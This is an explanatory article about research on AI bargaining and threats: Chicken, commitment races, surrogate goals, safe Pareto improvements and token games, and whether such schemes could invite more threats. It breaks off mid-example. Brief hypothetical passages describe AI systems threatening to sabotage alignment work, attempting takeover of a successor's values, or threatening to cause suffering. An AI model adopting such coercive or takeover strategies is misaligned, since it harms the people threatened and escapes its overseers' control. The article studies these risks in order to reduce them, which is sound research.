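# Could research on AI bargaining and threats make conflict worse?

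## What is research on AI bargaining and threats, and what would count as making conflict worse?

Research on AI bargaining studies how advanced AI systems, or people acting through them, might settle disputes over things that several of them want, and why they might fail to. Much of it concerns threats. Researchers hope to prevent the worst outcomes of these disputes, including wars between AI systems, and they draw on game theory, international relations and computer science. They use "bargaining" broadly. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni follows the economist Thomas Schelling in applying the term to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy between national AI projects. Two AI systems might bargain over computing power, or over what values to give a successor they train together.

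The suspicion that this research could do harm came from inside the field. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda that shaped much of the later work, has a short section on downsides. Clifton wrote that a better understanding of commitment might make coercive threats more effective and more likely. He also pointed to the Cold War, when by some accounts strategists did more harm than good by naively applying idealised models of rationality.

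### Why parties fight when both lose

It is not obvious that clever parties should ever fight. Fighting destroys things, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. The game of Chicken shows one way they can miss it. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. With the payoffs that Clifton uses (driver A's first, then driver B's), the game looks like this:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
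|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does best by driving on if B is going to swerve, and by swerving if B is going to drive on. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver could gain by changing course alone, and a different driver wins in each. The payoffs in the table don't determine which one will occur. If each driver is confident that the other will swerve, both drive on and they crash.

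In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With these numbers, each drives on one time in ten. Swerving then earns −0.1 on average, and driving on earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, which is also −0.1, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy. They crash in one meeting out of a hundred, and both do worse on average than if they had agreed to swerve.

Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. B's best reply is to swerve, and A has won by giving up a choice. The trouble is that B can reason the same way. If both wheels go out of the window at the same moment, each driver has made a sensible-looking move and both get −10. (The scramble to bind oneself first is called a commitment race.)

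Chicken leaves out a lot, including that real disputants can talk and can usually divide what they are fighting over. Clifton adopts three standard explanations for war between rational states from the political scientist James Fearon: the parties cannot trust each other to keep to a settlement, they have private information about their strength and reasons to misstate it, or they cannot divide what is at stake. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued that the third explanation is weaker than it looks. Suppose an indivisible territory is worth 100 to each of two countries, and both agree that the first would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while drawing lots at the same odds is worth 60 and 40. Both countries therefore do better by drawing lots, but the loser has to honour the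 draw, which brings back the problem of trust.

### Demands, threats and commitments

A *demand* is the share of a disputed good that a party insists on. *Bargaining failure* occurs when the parties hold incompatible demands and carry out costly conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) gives an example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, much as a driver in Chicken can commit to going straight by throwing out the steering wheel. Each system needs a little time to verify what the other has done, and both lock in 60% before either finds out that the demands add up to 120%.

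A *threat* is a declared intention to do something harmful unless the target concedes. Most importantly, it is something the threatener would not otherwise want to do. In Clifton's threat game, a target who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener only loses by carrying out the threat, since doing so cannot undo the refusal. A target who sees this will not give in, and in standard game theory nobody carries out such threats in a single encounter between rational parties.

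People do carry out threats at their own expense. Clifton mentions the Ultimatum Game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players regularly reject unfair splits. Reputation can also make a threat believable, if the threatener expects to meet others later. So can removing one's own option to back down.

That last move is a *credible commitment*, a way of binding one's own future conduct that others can verify. Schelling (1980) describes several everyday forms. A driver can go too fast to stop in time. A party can hand the decision to somebody with a motive to carry out the threat, as when a firm passes its claims to an insurance company. Or it can arrange to look like a coward in public if it backs down. A threat's effect depends mainly on whether the target believes it. Schelling stresses that a threat can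 work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, and Slantchev (2014) argues the same in *National Security Strategy*.

A *warning*, by contrast, tells the other party what the speaker would want to do anyway. For example, a landlord might warn a tenant that he will let the flat to someone else if the rent stops. The tenant can believe this without any commitment from the landlord, because finding a paying tenant is in the landlord's interest whatever the first one says.

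An *offer* is harder to separate from a threat, because the two can have the same form. A robber in an alley can say "Your money or your life", but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks in its article on coercion, a drug company could make the same proposal to a customer whose life its drug would save. The usual test is whether refusing would leave the target worse off than if no proposal had been made. The robber is making a threat, because his victim would normally keep both money and life. A salesman who withholds a holiday from a customer who doesn't pay leaves that customer no worse off, so he is making an offer.

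The test gives an unclear answer when the normal course of events is itself bad. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating in exchange for some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. AI could raise similar cases. In DiGiovanni's bargaining model, the things AI systems might bargain over include compensation for committing not to sabotage work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Whether such a system is making an offer or a threat depends on whether sabotage counts as the expected course of events. Anyone who wants to count threats, or have a machine detect them, has to settle this first.

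### Why AI systems, and why suffering

People are bad at making binding commitments. Someone who swears to walk away from a deal can change their mind later, and nobody else can verify what they intend. AI systems might be better at it. An AI system could deploy subagents bound to instructions that the other side can audit, or train a successor with a fixed demand and let it negotiate. Two systems could also show each other their code.

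In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's source code could sustain cooperation. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. Neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, because any change to the code triggers betrayal. This makes cooperation stable in a game where it normally isn't. The same ability would serve a threatener just as well, because a program that can show it will carry out its threat is committed more reliably than a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

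How much of this will be possible is an open question. Clifton notes that verifying code proves less about behavior than it seems to, since a robot's program might return "cooperate" while the robot's hand presses the other button. He also observes that AI systems lack evolved signals such as visible anger, which help people show that they mean what they say. These arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, and DiGiovanni's bargaining model deliberately avoids assuming that AI systems will be able to check each other's source code.

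Some researchers care about AI bargaining and threats because of *s-risk*, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, works on reducing s-risks from advanced AI. Threats matter here because a threatener gains by choosing whatever the target most wants to prevent, so threats are more likely than accidents to involve the worst possible outcomes.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of an AI system that controls valuable resources and has inferred what humans want by observing them. A second system that wants the resources would look for the most effective way to violate those human preferences, which might be killing people. If the people behind the first system care above all about preventing suffering, the second system would gain most by threatening to cause suffering. It could do this without being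 cruel, as long as it was indifferent to the harm and had a reason to make its threats credible.

### Who works on this

The field is small, and the same few names recur. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with surrogate goals (added goals that give threateners something harmless to target) in unpublished work at the centre in 2016. Tobias Baumann named the idea and made it public in a 2017 post. Jesse Clifton's agenda followed in January 2020. In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general and formal version of the idea, called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). These are changes to the way parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The centre's April 2026 SPI agenda is about getting AI systems to use SPIs, or at least keeping that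 option open.

This work is part of the larger field of cooperative AI, which tries to make self-interested actors better at cooperating without changing what they want. Its tools include ways for AI systems to audit one another and protocols for conditional commitments. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider a wider range of technical work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) They include cooperative AI, but also attempts to improve AI systems' understanding of the human preferences relevant to cooperation, and to keep the systems from acquiring conflict-prone preferences such as spite. They assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to deserve attention. That is fair in a technical paper, but it leaves the scale of the problem a matter of judgement.

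The work has also started to move from theory towards practice. In a review of its activities in 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it was drafting policies to propose to AI companies and studying when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. Mistakes in the theory do more harm once companies train systems on it.

### What would count as worse

Research on AI bargaining and threats could change at least four things: how many threats parties make, how often they carry them out, how much harm each carried-out threat does, and who gains bargaining power. These need not all change in the same direction, so "more conflict" is too blunt a measure of whether the research made things worse.

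The first three multiply to give the total harm from threats. If parties make *n* threats, carry out a fraction *q* of them, and each of those does harm *h*, the total is *n* × *q* × *h*. A scheme that cuts *h* by nine tenths lowers the total unless *n* × *q* rises at least tenfold, because threats become more common, parties carry out a larger share of them, or both. That is a wide margin, if the scheme really cuts *h* by that much. Incompatible demands should be counted the same way, even when nobody makes a threat. Two parties that each silently commit to demanding 60% of what they are dividing can destroy as much as an extortionist.

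A low *q* can mislead, because a target that always gives in never sees a threat carried out but, in Clifton's game, loses 5 to anyone who threatens it. Shifts in bargaining power therefore matter too. Baumann says clearly that surrogate goals do not stop a target from losing resources to extortion, or a malicious agent from using those resources to become more powerful. According to DiGiovanni's SPI agenda, attempts to reduce conflict can backfire in two ways through demands alone. A party that demands more is more likely to make demands that clash with someone else's, and one that demands less can be exploited. Whether a shift in power makes things worse overall depends on who gains and what they do next, so people who agree about the other three quantities may still disagree about this one.

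All four should be judged against what AI systems would have done if nobody had done the research. A war between AI systems that had read about SPIs would not show that the research backfired if the same war would have broken out anyway. And even if an SPI leaves everyone better off than under their original strategies, the research could still make conflict worse, because knowing that the SPI is available could change which strategies they start from.

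Nobody can observe this baseline, and views on it differ. The same 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk sequence sets two conditions for conflict research to make any difference. First, capable AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid materially costly conflict. Second, either building systems that try to do what their overseers want must be insufficient to prevent such conflict, or it must be possible to reduce conflict even where that effort fails. DiGiovanni grants that SPIs "will likely be used by default" and rests the case for working on them on the chance that early AI systems or their developers close off the option by mistake. This concession reduces the expected benefits of the work and some of the expected harms. If AI systems would invent SPIs unaided, they would probably invent better threats unaided too, so a paper that describes either changes less than its author hopes or fears. The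 research could still affect when AI systems develop these methods and which systems have them first.

This research could backfire in several ways, increasing the harm it was meant to reduce. Harmless substitutes for threats might invite more threats or bolder demands. Others might exploit an AI system that adopts such a scheme. Work on commitments might push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought things through. Training or prompting AI systems with ideas about bargaining might change how readily they escalate. Published work on threats might be most useful to those who want to make them.

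## How are surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements meant to reduce harm?

A surrogate goal changes what happens when a threatener follows through, but it doesn't stop people from making threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* using the example of a business owner who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent.

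A rival wants the owner out of the local market. She tells his agent that unless he leaves, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. This is the default threat. She has no other reason to run the advertisements. If the agent gives in, she gets the market. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, his business suffers, and she still doesn't have the market.

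The owner therefore gives his agent the added goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, and has it try exactly as hard at this as at preventing her from spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Once she knows this, she can threaten to burn the money instead and expect the agent to give in just as often. If it refuses, she burns $100 and the owner loses nothing.

Burning money works well as the surrogate threat because people rarely do it for its own sake, so a goal of preventing it should seldom affect the agent's other behavior. Baumann's original example was a stranger goal, preventing the creation of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter.

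To illustrate the owner's gain with invented numbers, suppose the market is worth 10 to each side, the agent refuses 20% of the time, and the rival always follows through after a refusal. Either running the advertisements or burning the money would cost the rival 1, and the advertisements would do 50 units of harm to the owner.

| Expected result per threat | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
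| Transfer to the rival | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Harm to the owner from carried-out threats | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 |
| Owner's total loss | 18 | 8 |
| Rival's gain after her costs | 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 | 7.8 |

In the product *n* × *q* × *h*, the harm per carried-out threat (*h*) falls to zero, while the number of threats (*n*) and the fraction carried out (*q*) should stay the same. The owner still loses 8 on average each time someone threatens him.

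A surrogate goal also leaves the rival as well off as before, and nobody has to work out how strong her position is. If the owner instead committed his agent never to give in, she would lose something and might resist. He could pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to guess how she would otherwise have behaved.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

For this to work, the agent has to concede to both threats equally often. If it concedes less often to threats to burn money, the rival will go back to threatening advertisements, and if it concedes more often, it has become easier to extort. The surrogate threat also has to cost the rival about as much to carry out as the default threat. And the rival has to be able to verify all this, because the owner would do best with an agent that seemed to dread burned money but ignored every threat to burn it.

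Even if he meets these conditions exactly, the rival gets 7.8 either way, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. One remedy Oesterheld and colleagues mention is to make the agent concede less often to default threats. But a rival who doesn't understand surrogate goals will keep making default threats, and the agent will now refuse her more often.

The other remedy is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper. DiGiovanni's agenda on safe Pareto improvements expresses this with a cost ratio, α. An agent's policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 1.05, the agent is as likely to concede to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat to spend $105 on advertisements. Since the agent refuses a fifth of the time, the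 surrogate threat costs the rival $20 on average and the default threat costs her $21. Switching therefore saves her a dollar on average, and the owner's business is no longer at risk.

This definition concerns only how the agent responds to threats. An agent meets it by reliably conceding as though it had a new goal, even if it doesn't have one. Giving the agent a surrogate goal is one way to produce that behavior.

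If both sides know all the costs, α need only be slightly above 1. But suppose the rival can buy $100 of advertisements for $50 and the agent doesn't know this. She will then switch only if α is above 2. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, this kind of private information creates a trade-off, because raising α makes the threatener more willing to switch but weakens the target's bargaining position. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a case in which only the threatener knows how much carrying out the threat would damage its reputation or provoke third parties.

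Doubt about the agent's sincerity also raises the α required. If one unit in the table is $100, the market is worth $1,000 to the rival and the default threat earns her $780 on average. If she suspects that the agent would concede to a surrogate threat only 79% of the time, instead of 80%, the surrogate threat would have to cost her less than $48 to carry out to match that $780, which means an α of about 2.1. One percentage point matters this much because the prize is worth much more to her than the threat costs. The figures are invented, but threats are most attractive when carrying them out costs little relative to what they can win. An α only slightly above 1 therefore looks optimistic unless the agent's policy is very easy to verify.

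### The Demand Game

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The formal theory comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. The payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

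| | B demands, army | B refrains, army | B demands, no army | B refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so each does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3.

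The two parliaments don't make these choices themselves. Each appoints a commission and by default tells it to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments trust their commissions but have no idea how they will play, or even how likely war is. They can, however, give public and binding instructions, and they can change both the options a commission may choose from and the payoffs it tries to maximise. (Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest imagining a contract that pays the commission according to the outcome.)

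So the parliaments agree on new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and if both demand the desert, each commission must treat the result as −3, as if it were a war, although each country would really get 1.

| | Default, with armies | Payoffs the commissions now pursue | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
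| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same problem as before under different names, so they should solve it in the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both claim the desert without armies, and each country gets 1. In the other three cases nothing changes. The parliaments know, without estimating the chance of war, that they can't lose by this.

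They could try to estimate it. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But there is no generally accepted way to predict which equilibrium two experts will settle on, so Oesterheld and Conitzer define an SPI without probabilities. A new game is an SPI on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much when the delegates play it as when they play the original.

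The proof relies on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse for them than some other option no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The choices without armies can therefore be removed from the original game. The second is that, once those options are gone, delegates play two games in corresponding ways if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each outcome of the original game can therefore be matched to one in the new game.

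Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, and by the standards of game theory they are. But they concede that the assumption about bad options generally fails if delegates can make binding commitments or play repeatedly, and researchers in this area worry most about AI systems that can make commitments. Schelling's work raises an objection to the assumption about matching games, because it showed that people often coordinate using labels and context. A commission might be bolder when no soldiers will die, even if its contract penalises a clash as heavily as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. That keeps the theorem valid, but whoever builds a real delegate still has to make it treat a harmless clash like a war.

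Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5. To guard against this, each instruction can tell the commission to raise an army and demand the desert if the other side's instruction is different. A country that deviates then gets 0 at best.

An owner can adopt a surrogate goal alone, and Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of an SPI that is also one-sided. Two people each deploy a robot. The robots have to choose between two projects and usually do better on the same one, but their owners prefer different projects. Robot 1 also has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner forbids theft, so Robot 2 can guard the resource less closely. On its own, this would change what Robot 1 has at stake in the choice of project,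 and might change which project the robots settle on, so she also tells Robot 1 to value the projects as it would if it were stealing under guard. The robots then choose between the projects as before, and both owners do better in every case, for instance getting 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4.

### Improving on any starting point

In the Demand Game, the one default is that the commissions play the true game. DiGiovanni's agenda defines SPIs more generally. Let **p** list the programs the parties would follow, and let **P** be the set of all such lists under consideration. A program is a commitment that can depend on the other parties' commitments. An SPI is a transformation **f** such that, for every **p** in **P**, every party does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version is roughly the special case where **p** consists of the delegates' way of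 playing plus the true game, and **f** replaces the game but not the way of playing.

The difference matters because, as Oesterheld himself pointed out, the proof for the Demand Game shows only that the new instructions beat the default ones. They may not beat every other instruction a parliament might give, such as "demand the desert whatever happens". A transformation that improves on any programs it is given also improves on this aggressive instruction.

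To explain how a *renegotiation program* is meant to work, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over what values to give a successor. System A's program demands a 50% share for its own values no matter what. System B's program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Now each system adds a clause. If the other side has no renegotiation program, the system acts as it would have originally. If the other side has one, the system makes the same demand as before, but when the demands clash, it proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The two proposals match, so both sides do this. B is no more reasonable than before and the systems still fight for control, but both prefer this to the doomsday device. The systems also had to propose the same alternative, and when several improvements are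 possible, choosing among them can cause another dispute.

*Simulated conflict* is a variant in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war. For the two countries disputing an indivisible territory, a real war was worth 40 and 20 on average. An accurate simulation would be worth 60 and 40, the same as drawing lots, except that the simulation determines the odds and the countries rely on a binding commitment instead of trust. They would still have to agree on a simulator, and each would have a motive to exaggerate the strength of its forces. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent but notes important disanalogies.

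### Token games

It is hard to verify that a delegate treats a harmless clash as a war, and it may be impossible if the delegate is a person or a committee. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. In a *token game*, each party writes a move on paper and they turn the papers over together. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the parties have committed in advance to act in the real dispute according to the result. They can play the game themselves, without a delegate, and keep their own preferences.

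Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties make payments to each other as well. One of their examples is a game of Chicken in which driver B has an extra option, to concede:

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede, because swerving always pays B more. But conceding produces the largest total, so the drivers can agree to use it and share the proceeds. Their token game has these payoffs:

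| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", A dares, B concedes, and A pays B 3. Every payoff *v* in the original game (leaving out the option to concede) becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The drivers therefore face the same incentives on a smaller scale and should make the same choices. No new payoff is lower than the one it replaces.

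If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Some chance of a crash has to remain because the drivers are acting on their own preferences, so a clash must still hurt them in proportion. In the Demand Game, the clash could be harmless because the commissions were pursuing payoffs that weren't the countries' own. Token games are easier to verify, but some of the real harm remains.

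Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way to remove even that, if the drivers can find someone to bet with. Take the same game without the option to concede. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, and the crash is worth −18. The drivers sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both of them write "dare". If both do, they choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay out 24, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a crash. An outsider who expects each driver to dare one time in six should be willing to pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for the security, and the drivers split the money. The scheme assumes that the drivers can cover the payout, but a party facing its own destruction may not own anything valuable enough.

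Without an outsider, this ordinary game of Chicken has no token-game SPI, even if the drivers can pay each other. To keep the incentives the same, a token game has to replace each of a player's payoffs *v* with *mv* + *b*, using the same *m* and *b* for all of them. Whichever driver wins, neither can get more without the other getting less, so an SPI has to leave both drivers' payoffs for winning and losing unchanged. If two different payoffs stay the same under this formula, all of them do, including the payoff for the crash.

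Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often these methods work by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, in sizes from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Altering delegates' payoffs made an SPI possible in about 6% of the games, plain token games did so in 9%, and token games with payments did so in 46%. In 33% of all the games, however, token games with payments could make only one of the players better off. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these rates are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often AI systems could use one.

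### What the guarantee covers

An SPI leaves every party to the dispute at least as well off, but the definition doesn't cover effects on anyone else. If two AI systems both preferred a new way of fighting to their old one, the change would be an SPI for them even if it were worse for everyone living nearby.

The guarantee also compares outcomes with and without the SPI for the same original strategies. But parties who expect an SPI to soften any conflict might choose different strategies to begin with, so DiGiovanni claims only that SPIs don't shift bargaining power "all else equal". Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia would have appointed commissions that each demand the desert a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.75. Knowing that a clash will no longer mean war, Bobbesia instead appoints a commission that always demands the desert. Aliceland's commission does best by refraining,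 and Aliceland gets 0. The new instructions are still an SPI, because Aliceland would also have got 0 against that commission without them. But if Bobbesia would not have appointed such a commission while war was possible, the SPI has left Aliceland 0.75 worse off.

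## Would harmless substitute threats lead to more threats or higher demands?

People with insurance against a loss sometimes take less care to avoid it. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and DiGiovanni uses the comparison to explain why a party might hesitate to join a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If the other side expects the SPI to soften any conflict, it may bargain harder. The argument that this would make matters worse has four premises:

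1. A surrogate goal or SPI makes conflict cheaper for at least one party.
2. That party knows this while it can still choose how hard to bargain.
3. Cheaper conflict gives it a reason to make more threats, refuse more of them or demand more.
4. Some conflicts still take their original, harmful form, for instance because a threatener has never heard of the surrogate goal.

If all four are true, the conflicts that the scheme fails to soften become more common.

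Which side has a reason to be bolder depends on the scheme. In the example of the business owner and his rival, the rival loses $100 whether she burns the money or spends it on hostile advertisements. The scheme makes conflict less harmful only for the owner, so the main worry is that he will refuse more often. The rival has a reason to threaten more only if burning money is easier for her in some other way. In the Demand Game, two countries give up their armies but bargain as if they still had them. This makes conflict less harmful for both countries, so either might demand more.

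### How much extra conflict would cancel the benefit?

Suppose that threats become *m* times as frequent, that the target refuses *r* times as often, and that the scheme deflects a share *d* of the threats that threateners carry out. The total harm is then *m* × *r* × (1 − *d*) times what it was before, so it rises only if that product is greater than 1. Here are some cases with invented numbers:

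| Share deflected (*d*) | Threats (*m*) | Refusals (*r*) | Harm compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | × 5 | × 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | × 3 | × 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | × 4 | × 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | × 3 | × 1 | 1.5 |

A scheme that deflects nearly all threats can still work after a large change in behavior, but one that deflects half of them fails once threats more than double. An agent that used to refuse 20% of threats can at most refuse all of them, so *r* can't exceed 5. Extra refusals won't necessarily discourage threateners. The rival in the earlier example gains 10 when the agent concedes and loses only 1 when it refuses, so the rival gains on average from threatening until the agent refuses about 91% of the time.

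Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game for Chicken gives a less arbitrary value of *d*, since a clash in the token game still leads to a real crash with probability 5/12. If the drivers dare as often as before, total crashes increase only if confrontations become more than 2.4 times as common. Some increase in confrontations is likely, because the token game makes them worth more to the drivers. When each driver dares one time in six, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, a confrontation is worth about 2.7 to each driver without the token game and 3.8 with it, so a driver who could get 3 by staying at home would now go out.

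The formula assumes that the scheme deflects the same share of new threats as of old ones, which may be too pessimistic. If rivals make twenty extra threats because burning money is convenient, and all twenty are threats to burn money, carrying them out does no extra harm. For harm to rise through threats alone, *default* threats, here of hostile advertising, have to become more common. But as long as the agent responds to default threats exactly as it did before, threateners gain no more from them than they used to. A threatener might still invest in making its threats believable because it gains from surrogate threats, and then also threaten targets that have no surrogate goal. That is possible, but the usual moral-hazard argument is not enough to show it.

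The formula also leaves out what the target concedes. In the earlier example, each default threat cost the owner 18 on average: 8 in concessions and 10 in harm to his business. If his surrogate goal deflects 90% of threats but triples their number, the harm falls from 10 to 3 while the concessions rise from 8 to 24, so his total loss rises to 27. Even with perfect deflection, he loses more than before if threats become more than 2.25 times as frequent. Somebody who cares only about suffering might accept the larger loss, unless the rival spends her winnings on causing suffering or making further threats.

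### When the substitute is cheaper to threaten

Baumann raised this problem in his original post. He called a surrogate goal *threatener-neutral* if it leaves threats against the target as attractive as before, *threatener-friendly* if it makes them more attractive, and *threatener-hostile* if it makes them less attractive. He pointed out that a threat to create his platinum sphere might be more attractive than a death threat, because death threats are illegal. Burning money might likewise be legal and leave the threatener's reputation unharmed, even when the default threat would be a crime.

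This can matter a great deal, as a later model by Baumann helps to show. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, the settlement that maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with failing to agree. Let *T* be the target's loss if the threatener follows through, *C* the threatener's own cost, and *c* the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. If they fail to agree, the target expects to lose *cT* and the threatener expects to lose *cC*. If the target instead pays *R*, it is better off by *cT* − *R* and the threatener by *cC* + *R*. The product of these two gains is largest when

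*R* = *c*(*T* − *C*)/2.

Suppose that *c* is 0.2 and *T* is 50, and that the default threat is a crime for which the threatener would lose 40 through punishment and damaged reputation. The target then pays 1. If the threatener would lose only 1 by carrying out the surrogate threat, and the agent dreads it just as much, the target pays 4.9. If the threatener would have lost 50 or more by committing the crime, the target would have paid nothing before, so the surrogate goal makes extortion newly profitable. Baumann notes that the right starting point for this kind of calculation is debatable, and that he cares more about the direction of the effect than its size.

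The agent could fix this by counting prison and reputational damage as part of a threat's cost. DiGiovanni's definition of concession equivalence already allows for this, because it compares threats by what they would cost the threatener to carry out. The agent would then ignore a threat to burn 1 and respond only to a threat to burn about 40. But costs differ between threateners. A company fears prosecution, while an anonymous AI system with no reputation might be able to carry out the default threat for 1. If the agent responds only to surrogate threats to burn 40, the anonymous system will stick to the default threat. If the agent responds to surrogate threats to burn 1, the company can extort it at little cost.

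Baumann adds that the difficulty of carrying out a threat can change over time. For example, better mining might make platinum spheres easy to produce. He suggests choosing a surrogate goal similar enough to the original that both become easier or harder to threaten together. The surrogate could vary with the circumstances, but somebody would still have to work out the right one for each situation.

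A surrogate goal that makes threats less attractive leaves threateners worse off, so they may punish a target for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about, because nothing else could deter it from adopting the goal. Baumann doesn't rule out such measures, but he suggests that a target adopt a neutral surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later, tougher measures is aimed at the surrogate.

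Surrogate goals become more complicated still when there are several targets. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to stay alive. If she and her relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only Alice, while a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. A threatener may therefore prefer the death threat. If people whose concerns only partly overlap share a surrogate goal, each may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted someone else.

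### When refusing costs the target nothing

Once threats are harmless, the owner no longer has a selfish reason to let his agent give in. Conceding loses him a market worth 10, and refusing loses him nothing if the rival only burns her own money. But an agent that really has the surrogate goal treats refusing as a loss of 50, so it would concede. The owner would therefore like to overrule it.

A language model might reach the same conclusion without being told to. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a model that recognises a surrogate threat may be less likely to give in, because the threat would not really harm the user.

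If the agent refuses more often only when the rival threatens to burn money, the rival will notice and go back to threatening the agent with advertisements. The scheme will then have achieved nothing, but the harm will only return to its old level. It is more dangerous if the agent treats both threats alike and refuses both more often. Anyone who still makes default threats, perhaps out of ignorance, will then meet more refusals and carry out more real harm.

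### The merchant and the bandits

Vojtěch Kovařík worked through this case in 2021. His main objection was that the usual argument for SPIs considers a single dispute and assumes the parties have already chosen their representatives. It then shows that the parties gain by softening the worst outcome. This would be right if a fairy appeared without warning, after everybody had sent out their representatives, and offered to replace the worst outcomes with better ones. But if people know in advance that the fairy is coming, they may choose different representatives.

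Kovařík's example is a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. By default the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in. Under the SPI, they come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. The payoffs are as follows, with the merchant's first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
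| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

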